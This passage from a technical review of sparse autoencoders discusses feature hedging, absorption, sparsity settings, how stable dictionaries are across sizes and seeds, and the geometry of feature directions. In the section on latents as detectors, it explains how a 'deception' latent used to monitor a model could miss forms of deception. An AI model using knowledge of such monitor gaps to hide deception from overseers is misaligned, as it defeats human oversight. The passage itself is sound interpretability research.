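*Feature Hedging* tests this using SAEs with one latent on inputs with two perpendicular features. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how the second depended on it.

- When the two features were independent, the latent represented the first one correctly.
- When the second feature occurred only with the first, the latent included it at about a quarter of the first feature's weight. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because including the second feature never makes the latent activate on additional inputs.
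- When the second feature was merely more common alongside the first, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one.
- When the second feature was less common alongside the first, the latent included a negative amount of it, whatever the penalty.

Adding a second latent solved the problem for features that were merely correlated, positively or negatively. For a hierarchy, it replaces hedging with absorption.

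To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been mixing in a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that component. To calculate the hedging degree, they took the difference between the two versions of each old latent, measured its average size along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the same quantity for 64 random directions. Using only decoder directions helps exclude absorption, which affects when a general latent activates but not its direction.

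On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers tested dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. In one case, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192, and the new latent responded to CSS, the code that styles web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link CSS files. Hedging predicts this kind of relationship, since "rel" can link other kinds of file too.

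A positive hedging degree shows that the new latents removed something from the old ones, but not that the network represents what they removed as a separate feature. The evidence for that interpretation comes from the artificial data, where the features are known.

### When L0 is wrong

Correlated features can also mix when the dictionary has enough latents but too few are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrate this with five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two are present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started another SAE from this correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first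 feature. When the correlations were negative, the latents gained a negative component instead.

Negative correlations are common in language because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest, for example, that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average, the researchers trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. Only the SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, none were. Yet at an L0 of 5, the SAE with the wrong latents had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary made of the true features (4.88). Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

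The number of active features in a real model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should be more similar. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the correct L0. They also trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers built on a few latents performed best near that value. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

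An L0 of 200 is a rough guide. For layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the similarity was almost flat across a wide range of higher L0 values, so the measure is more useful for ruling out a very low L0 than for finding the best one. There may be no single correct value, since at an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, which suggests that L0 was too low for some features and too high for others.

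The table brings these results together.

| Change to the SAE | Absorption | Mixing of correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| More latents | Increases | Decreases, but not to zero |
| Fewer latents | Decreases | Increases |
| Lower L0 | Increases | Increases once L0 is too low |
| Higher L0 | Decreases | Decreases at first, then increases |

Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Raising L0 from a low value reduces both, until the latents begin to mix features in new ways. It also makes first-letter latents less precise, and Karvonen and colleagues found that latents are often easier for people to interpret at low L0. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their tests, which is below the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour. Matryoshka SAEs also face the trade-off between absorption and hedging, because their small inner dictionaries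 hedge.

### Latents as detectors

Suppose a user finds a latent for which the examples that activate it most strongly all involve deception, and uses it to monitor a model. Absorption would make the monitor miss particular kinds of deception, and hedging would make it respond partly to whatever tends to accompany deception.

Single latents carry useful information, but one is rarely enough. In SAEBench, the best latent for a concept was a clearly better classifier than the best single coordinate of the residual stream, which had an accuracy of 0.65 on Gemma-2-2B. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents on 113 classification tasks. The best single latent had an average accuracy of 0.763, and the best five together had 0.800. These figures varied by only 0.001 to 0.002 across random seeds, much less than the gap between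 them. On a different set of tasks, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* reports accuracies of about 0.75 with one latent and 0.93 with twenty.

Absorption and splitting would both produce such a gap, but so would a concept that the network itself represents with several features. For instance, the network might have separate features for "contains a capital L" and "contains a lowercase L" instead of one for "contains the letter L".

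*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary probes that work directly on the activations, including logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe. The 113 yes-or-no tasks, all on Gemma-2-9B, included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The SAE classifiers could use 16 or 128 latents, an easier test for the SAEs than allowing only one.

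Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a researcher who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to new examples. When SAE classifiers were among the options, this researcher chose them on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the new examples fell slightly. The SAE classifiers also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. When some training labels were deliberately wrong, logistic regression on the activations again did better on average than the SAE classifiers.

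Classifiers that used latents often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one of eight such tasks, the classifier had to recognise the phrase "living room" after the researchers changed the language of the text. Its eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, by 0.024. Irrelevant latents, rather than gaps in the relevant one, therefore caused part of the failure.

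*Feature Hedging* suggests that hedging and absorption are among the main reasons SAEs do worse than probes, but the comparison on 113 tasks does not isolate their contribution. Classifiers improved with higher L0, as expected if a low L0 damages latents. Width made little difference, so the rise in absorption with width cannot have had a large net effect on these tasks.

A probe is usually the better choice for a user who has labelled examples of a property. But an SAE needs no labels, so it can point to properties that nobody had thought to test for. After finding such a property through a latent, the user can label examples and measure how many the latent misses. Without that check, an inactive "deception" latent is weak evidence that deception is absent.

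## Whether larger dictionaries settle on a fixed set of features

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover the network's true features. The loss gives little reason to expect this, since at unlimited size it favours a separate latent for every ray of data. But practical dictionaries are far smaller than that, so researchers have compared them to see whether they learn more or less similar features as they grow.

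### Dictionaries with millions of latents

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with 34 million latents. The paper describes latents that respond to the same concept in several languages, and even in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

Splitting continued at this scale. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) notes that the largest Claude dictionary had separate latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio, while a smaller one had a broader latent for San Francisco. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a different kind of change, in which a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent at all.

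A larger dictionary can reduce reconstruction error either by adding new features or by dividing old ones more finely, so a falling error does not show which is happening. Gao and colleagues fitted the error with a power law in dictionary size plus a constant. Shi and colleagues give the exponent as about −0.26 for GPT-2 small, so each doubling of the dictionary removed about 16% of the error above the constant. For random Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions, the exponent was −0.04, or about 3% per doubling. Larger dictionaries therefore capture real structure in the activations, which could be of either kind.

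### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness with stitching, which adds latents from one SAE to another. Neither SAE needs retraining, because an SAE's output is a sum over its latents.

The researchers trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. They then added each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary individually to the 768-latent dictionary. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent carried information that the small dictionary lacked. If the error rose, the small dictionary already represented that information, and the combined dictionary included it twice.

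Adding a latent from the larger dictionary to the small one usually reduced the error if the latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour there was below 0.7, and usually increased it if the similarity was above 0.7. Leask and colleagues call the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents. Of the larger dictionary's 1,536 latents, 657 were novel. One responds to "make sure", and its closest neighbours in the small dictionary have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. Adding all 657 reduced the small dictionary's error by almost 10%, so the small dictionary was incomplete. With the same procedure, novel latents appeared at each of four doublings in dictionary size, up to 12,288 latents.

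Reconstruction latents cannot simply be added to the small dictionary, but they can replace the latents they resemble there. These swaps almost always lowered L0, as expected from the sparsity argument. Some were ordinary splits, in which two narrow latents replaced a broad one. In others, as expected from Till's argument, one latent from the larger dictionary combined several from the smaller one and resembled each of them, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

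Shi and colleagues point out that the division into two groups depends on a cut-off in a continuous range of similarities. The best cut-off varied between models. Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would count as novel in GPT-2 small but as a refinement in Gemma-2-2B.

### Breaking latents into further latents

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the directions of another SAE's latents. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and was trained on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-latents active for each direction. It decomposed the latent for Albert Einstein into a sum of meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

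The researchers checked these decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asking which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often compositions of latents in smaller ones, and that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit the task.

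The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, and the other 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Likewise, the merged latent (d + l)/√2 in the labrador example contains the dog direction, so a meta-SAE could find "dog" in it even though the network also has a separate labrador feature. Shi and colleagues add that the method examines only the dictionary's weights. It does not show that GPT-2 itself assembles "Einstein" from these parts.

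### Changing only the random seed

If an SAE finds a network's own features, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. In a control experiment with two dictionaries of 3,072 latents, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one matched a latent in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports much lower agreement between larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of latents were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in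 a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual latents reappeared across 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs, but relatively few latents were near that average. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%.

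The table shows the average agreement between two SAEs of the same size. It includes Peng and colleagues' results for text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text.

| Study | Activations | Latents | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 3,072 | 94% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 75% |
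| Peng and colleagues | Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | 30% |

The models and matching rules differ, but Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement fell as they increased width alone. Stability also depends on the training method. When Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs at similar L0, the one trained with an L1 penalty had only 0.3% unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training reduced the unstable share, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

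Unstable latents also matter less. Removing stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a difference in number that compensated for the unstable latents' lower activation frequency. Unstable latents also responded more often to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

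The directions of unstable latents nevertheless concentrate in much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but features in the plane had matching latents in only about a quarter of runs. Two SAEs can represent the same plane with different sets of directions, so the plane is reproducible even when the latents differ. In GPT-2, the shared region is much larger than a plane, with an effective rank of about 60% of the activation's dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents. The artificial data therefore show one possible cause of instability, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not attribute every unstable latent to it.

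### Comparison with random directions

A clear description does not show that a latent is one of the network's features. One latent in Paulo and Belrose's first SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activations well, with a score of 0.87, but the latent paired with it in the second SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10.

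*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with baselines whose encoder or decoder stays frozen at random values. One test, automated interpretability, measures how well a language model can use a latent's description to predict when it will activate. Shi and colleagues report that the frozen baseline scored 0.87 on this test and a fully trained SAE scored 0.90. When classifiers used the best five latents for a concept, the frozen baselines trailed by only 3–8%. A version that let the decoder move slightly from its random start preserved the language model's predictions as well as ordinary ReLU SAEs did, and sometimes better.

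These results weaken any argument that a dictionary must be right because people can interpret it, but trained latents still differ from random ones. Shi and colleagues note that a frozen decoder did much worse in a test of controlling a specific behaviour through a few latents. Random directions would also fail the seed test, because the cosine between two of them in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04, which makes a match at 0.7 extremely unlikely.

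Trained SAEs could still agree because some directions stand out in the activations regardless of what the model has learned. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions could still score highly. Agreement between seeds therefore reflects something about a trained network that interpretability scores can miss, and even the 30% agreement on Llama is evidence of shared structure.

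### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues argue that we should expect much of the disagreement between dictionaries if a fixed set of features exists. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation combines at most K of M feature directions. If the features occur in enough combinations and their directions are distinct enough, any dictionary with fewer than M latents that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K latents at once.

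Practical dictionaries are shorter than M and reconstruct only approximately. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and number the features from most to least common. For a dictionary of m latents, the combined frequency of the features beyond the m-th is

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

The recovery principle is a theorem that a near-optimal dictionary has a close match for every feature with

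pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Since T(m) shrinks as m grows, the guaranteed list becomes longer and never loses an entry. Rare features remain outside it, which would explain why different runs disagree about them.

If feature frequencies fall in proportion to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of m, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees only twice as many. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger proportion of features than the guarantee covers.

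This need not contradict Till's argument that SAEs learn combinations of features, because the two results concern different losses. Till's argument involves an L1 penalty, which falls when combining features reduces total activation strength. In Peng and colleagues' theorem, the loss is only the reconstruction error, and the dictionary may use up to K latents on each input without penalty. Separate latents for the K features on an input already reconstruct it perfectly, so combining them can't lower the loss. If the researcher sets the limit below K, combinations become useful again.

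The theorem also applies only to dictionaries in which no latent is a sum of a few others. This excludes a dictionary with latents for "tree", "sidewalk" and "tree beside a sidewalk", which ordinary SAE training does not prevent.

A second theorem extends the result to hierarchies, provided that the strengths of general and specific features vary enough. In the earlier example with three breeds, a general latent was redundant because the strengths never changed. If the strengths of "dog" and "labrador" vary independently, a single latent cannot represent their changing ratio. An SAE allowed to use two latents for each dog then does best with one for "dog" and one for the breed. The theorem guarantees that these latents activate on the right inputs, but not that their directions are correct. The breed latent's direction can include a negative multiple of the dog direction without changing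 when either latent activates.

### Tests with 512 to 131,072 latents

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings from two models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, raising L0 from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. In the 32,768-latent dictionaries, the figures were 48% and 39%, even though there were only two larger dictionaries to match. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory implies.

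It also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across five training sets, including one with only Wikipedia-based data and one with no Wikipedia-based data. Principal components from the same data had a median match rate of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so similarity between the datasets does not by itself explain the overlap.

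The most surprising prediction is that general latents lost to splitting will return in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested this with hierarchical labels for word beginnings, places and species, choosing the best single latent for each label. At every level of the hierarchies, the average F1 score was highest in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Among words that start with "a", for example, one latent in the 512-latent dictionary activated on at least 88% of the words in each of the "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" groups. With 2,048 latents, the closest equivalent still activated on every "ah" word but only 24% of the "ab" words. With 131,072, a general latent again activated on at least 93% of each group.

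This recovery does not show that enlarging a dictionary is enough to undo splitting, because the dictionaries also differed in L0. The dictionary of 2,048 latents had an L0 of 32, and the largest had an L0 of 128. When Peng and colleagues used an L0 of 128 at smaller widths as well, the dip disappeared. The low L0 was therefore probably the main cause of the splitting, which fits the theorem's requirement for the right K and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work on L0.

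The largest Gemini dictionary contained both general and specific latents. The researchers used activation statistics to extract 114,762 general-specific pairs, some of which formed a chain from "food" to "potatoes" to "hash browns". A general latent qualified if it was active on at least 70% of the inputs that activated the specific one, so absorption could still keep it from activating on up to 30% of them.

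### What counts as the same latent

A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is loose enough to mistake a latent that has split for one that has persisted. In the example with three equally common breeds, the one dog latent in the smallest dictionary has a cosine of 0.82 with each of the three breed latents that later replace it, so a search by direction still finds a match even though the general latent is gone.

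Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation between their activation strengths, again with a threshold of 0.7. If dogs are rare in the data, the dog latent's correlation with each breed latent is only about 0.58, so this test would reject the match. At 4,096 latents, 60% of the Gemini latents and 66% of the Nemotron latents passed, so most of the persistence doesn't come from loose matching by direction. But if a dog latent stops activating only on labradors, which make up 30% of dogs, its correlation with the original is still about 0.84, so the test can miss absorption.

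Much of the apparent conflict with stitching comes from using different denominators. About 3,000 of the 4,096 latents in the smaller Gemini dictionary persist, but they make up only 2% of the largest dictionary. A large dictionary can keep most of a small one's latents and still consist almost entirely of new ones. Peng and colleagues agree that small dictionaries are incomplete.

Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more combinations, because combinations reduce the sparsity penalty. Peng and colleagues expect fewer, provided that L0 is high enough, and suggest that the cluster of San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet reflects an L0 that was too low. Existing experiments do not settle the disagreement, because they did not test what happens when L0 rises with width. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries had an L0 of 35 to 44 at every size.

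Results from language models give some reason to doubt that a higher L0 would produce agreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap at higher L0. Neither result rules out better agreement at the correct L0, which could be well above 80.

The two sides have also studied different kinds of activation. An embedding represents a whole text, and training places the embeddings of related texts close together. A residual-stream activation represents one token in context and also carries information that later layers need to predict the next token. A fixed list of topics could therefore describe embeddings well even if no similar list exists for language model layers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

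Even perfect agreement between dictionaries would not show that the network uses their latents as separate units. When GPT-2 small must predict which of two people's names comes next in a sentence, at least ten latents share the information about the order of the names, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme. In a September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have distinct causal roles. If ablating them one at a time changed the model's answers in different ways, the finer division would reflect the network's computation, but if each ablation had the same effect on its own prompts, they would more plausibly be fragments of one feature.

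## The arrangement of feature directions

Latents that share information tend to point in similar directions. The simplest form of the superposition hypothesis instead predicts that directions spread out and that it does not matter which features overlap.

### Polygons in toy models

Elhage and colleagues found this spreading when every feature was equally important, equally rare and independent of the rest. The trained directions resembled solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons settle on a sphere as they repel one another. Some features formed opposite pairs and others triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra, often with each group in its own set of dimensions.

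For directions of length one, the share of a dimension that feature i receives is

Dᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. In a triangle, each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with each of the other two, so D = 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and three features fill exactly two dimensions. The value is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon.

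These shapes depend on the toy model. When Elhage and colleagues made some features more important or rarer than others, the polygons bent and then abruptly changed into different ones. Features that rarely occurred together tended to share a group, while some correlated features merged into one. Shi and colleagues add that a model with a quadratic objective can favour one large block of overlapping directions over many small polygons. We should therefore not expect to find pentagons in a language model, but the weaker prediction that overlap is unrelated to meaning is worth testing.

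### Clusters, parallelograms and larger groups

The clusters that Bricken and colleagues found show that overlap between directions in trained dictionaries depends on meaning. Some of this clustering needs no special arrangement in the network, because splitting leaves latents such as "labrador" and "poodle" with a shared component. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that if a network represents a property along a curve, an SAE covers the curve with many local, partly redundant latents. Neighbouring latents on the curve then also form a cluster.

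Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for structure at three scales in Gemma-2-2B and its Gemma Scope dictionaries. At the smallest scale, they searched for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They computed the difference between every pair of vectors and grouped similar differences. They found mostly noise when they applied this search to the directions of SAE latents.

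To find out why, the researchers examined the model's own activations in an early layer, using word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. These parallelograms were also poor. The differences between paired words varied most along a direction that reflected word length, so "Switzerland" was out of place beside "Austria", "Vienna" and "Bern". The researchers then applied linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that best separate the relations from one another, and the parallelograms became much clearer. But this analysis uses the relation labels to choose its directions, so some improvement is guaranteed, and word pairs left out of the fitting would give a stronger test. The result also doesn't show that SAE latents form parallelograms, because it concerns only activations.

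The evidence at the middle scale is better. Li and colleagues took a layer-12 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41, ran 50,000 documents through the model, and recorded which latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens. They used these records, and not the latents' directions, to divide the latents into groups called lobes. With two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third lobe mainly split the English lobe into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

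They then tested whether the lobes also occupied different regions of activation space. The lobes matched clusters based on cosine similarity better than shuffled labels did, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier also predicted a latent's lobe from its direction, beating the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. The best measure of co-activity was the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

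Those figures rule out chance, but they don't measure the strength of the relationship. With thousands of latents, even a modest relationship can reach such values. Splitting would also contribute to the agreement. Latents for labradors and poodles are rarely active on the same token, but a document about dogs activates both, and their directions overlap.

At the largest scale, Li and colleagues measured the variance of the latents' directions along each principal component. The variance fell as a power of the component's rank, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24, whereas uniformly random directions would have nearly equal variance along every component. An exponent of −0.47 means the first component has almost nine times the variance of the hundredth, compared with about three times at −0.25. The decline was much steeper for latents than for activations.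 Li and colleagues did not determine what causes any of these patterns.

### Dense opposite pairs

Some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, although SAEs are supposed to find rare features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that these dense latents usually come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. The paper multiplied each latent's encoder similarity to every other latent by its decoder similarity to that same latent, and used the highest product as its score. Two opposite latents score (−1) × (−1) = 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the paper found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and the trend held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and for GPT-2 and Gemma.

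To test whether dense latents were accidents of training, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the layer-25 activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense latents appeared. When they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The activations must therefore contain particular directions that give rise to dense latents.

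The network uses at least some of these dense latents. Removing the direction of one such pair substantially changed the uncertainty of Gemma's next-token predictions. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the scaling step that follows, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust the confidence of its predictions. Other dense latents track the position in a sentence or paragraph, or promote next tokens that begin with a certain letter. One pair in layer 12 seemed to change meaning from text to text. In one document its two latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another they separated healthcare from a press conference.

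Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rare features, and others may span the right subspace without matching the network's own directions in it.

Dorrell explains why one direction needs two latents by deriving the pairs from the SAE objective, using data that vary along a single line. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so each latent can represent movement away from the decoder's offset c in only one direction along the line. When λ is small and reconstruction is nearly exact, the L1 penalty is proportional to the average distance between the data and c, which is smallest when c is the median of the data.

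Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 1 and 2. The table shows the mean L1 for two distributions of those values.

| Share of inputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Offset at 0, one latent | Offset at 1, two opposite latents |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the variable is above its minimum less than half the time, so the median is 0. Every other value lies on the same side of the median, and one latent is enough. In the second row, the variable is above its minimum on 70% of inputs, so the median is 1, with data on both sides. The best dictionary then has two opposite latents, each active on 30% of inputs. The derivation also explains why dense latents stop at about 50%, since at most half of the data can lie on either side of a median.

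A third latent for unusually high values would not help, because all values on one side of the offset can share a latent. When Dorrell gave a simulated dictionary ten latents, it used only two. A variable with only two values needs just one latent, which will represent the variable's absence if the variable is usually present.

The derivation covers one dimension, but a real SAE must use a single offset for all directions. The derivation still predicts that the pairs should vanish if strengths can be negative. According to Dorrell, they vanish in SAEs that keep the k strengths with the largest absolute values, positive or negative. The dense direction is thus in the network, and the SAE splits it into two latents.

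Opposite directions alone do not reveal how many features lie along a line. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines SAEs trained on a toy model in which two separate features point in opposite directions along the same axis. The SAE learned one latent for the axis, which was active on every test input for the first feature and on none for the second. A comparison that ignored signs still matched this latent to the second feature with a cosine similarity of 0.9997, and so counted both features as recovered.

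### Mendel's argument

If related features overlap more than unrelated ones, a list of features omits information about how their directions are arranged. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment. In it, an SAE has perfect reconstruction, and every latent has an accurate description in words. A colleague given only these descriptions builds a copy of the activation space by assigning each feature a random, nearly perpendicular direction. According to the simplest account of superposition, the copy should be as good as the original.

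Mendel expects the copy to be worse. The days of the week lie in order around a circle, and two-dimensional maps of SAE latents contain rich patterns. If a list of features were a complete description, those maps should show only noise. The copy would lose all this structure, and a network could do less with it. Sending the colleague the decoder matrix would solve the problem, but Mendel does not count the matrix as an explanation because nobody understands it any better than the network's weights.

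Mendel sees three ways forward. Researchers might have to explain each shape separately. They might add a theory of arrangement to superposition, such as a tree of general and specific features, although a tree would not explain a circle. Or a new theory might replace superposition. To illustrate the third, Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences matches their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other boats and other blue things. An SAE might find latents for "blue" and "boat", but these would be by-products of how the space is organised, not the parts it was built from.

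A researcher who worked on the circles paper replied that the team had grouped GPT-2 latents by cosine similarity and looked at plots of 500 clusters, most of which were not obviously interesting. Of about 2,000 clusters in the larger model Mistral-7B, only the days of the week and the months of the year were clearly interesting. The researcher added that the search might have missed shapes that do not show up in two-dimensional plots. These results count against the idea that striking shapes are everywhere, but not against Mendel's main claim, because ordinary clusters of related features carry information that the random copy would lose.

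Others objected to Mendel's remark that a more sophisticated account might also specify the correlations between features. If these are the dot products between directions, they determine the whole arrangement except for a rotation. In a review of the post, Scherlis agrees that cosine similarities carry meaning, but says that this concession undermines the post's argument. The objection is geometrically correct, but it doesn't explain why the features are arranged as they are. A dictionary of 24,576 latents in 768 dimensions contains about 19 million numbers but has about 302 million pairwise cosines, so a useful theory would have to predict the cosines from something simpler.

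### Words that occur together

One candidate is how often features occur together in the data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested it in a small autoencoder where the features were known. Each input was a passage from Wikipedia, reduced to a list of which of 10,000 common words it contained. The autoencoder squeezed this list into m dimensions and then estimated whether each word was present:

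estimate for word i = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The sum over all the other words is the interference, the part of the estimate that comes from overlap with their directions. If words occurred independently, the interference would be noise, and the best arrangement would keep the dot products small. But "December" and "Christmas" often occur in the same passage, so a positive dot product between their directions helps by raising the estimate for one when the other is present. A negative offset bᵢ and the ReLU suppress most of the false positives.

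Sharing directions in this way also keeps the weights small. If the autoencoder relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each word needs a direction of length about one, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of words. If it relies only on correlations, they add up to m, the number of dimensions. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 in the first case and 200 in the second. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights, therefore favours the second arrangement.

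The trained autoencoders behaved as expected. With 200 dimensions, words clustered into groups such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay. The months formed a circle in calendar order, because January shares more passages with December and February than with August. "Beatles" was almost impossible to recover when it was the only word in the input, but the surrounding words improved its estimate in 81% of the passages that contained it.

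In an experiment with 12 artificial features correlated in a ring, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the 2022 toy models, and with 12 it made them all perpendicular. The circle and the opposite pairs are both forms of superposition, and which one appears depends on the number of dimensions and the correlations between features.

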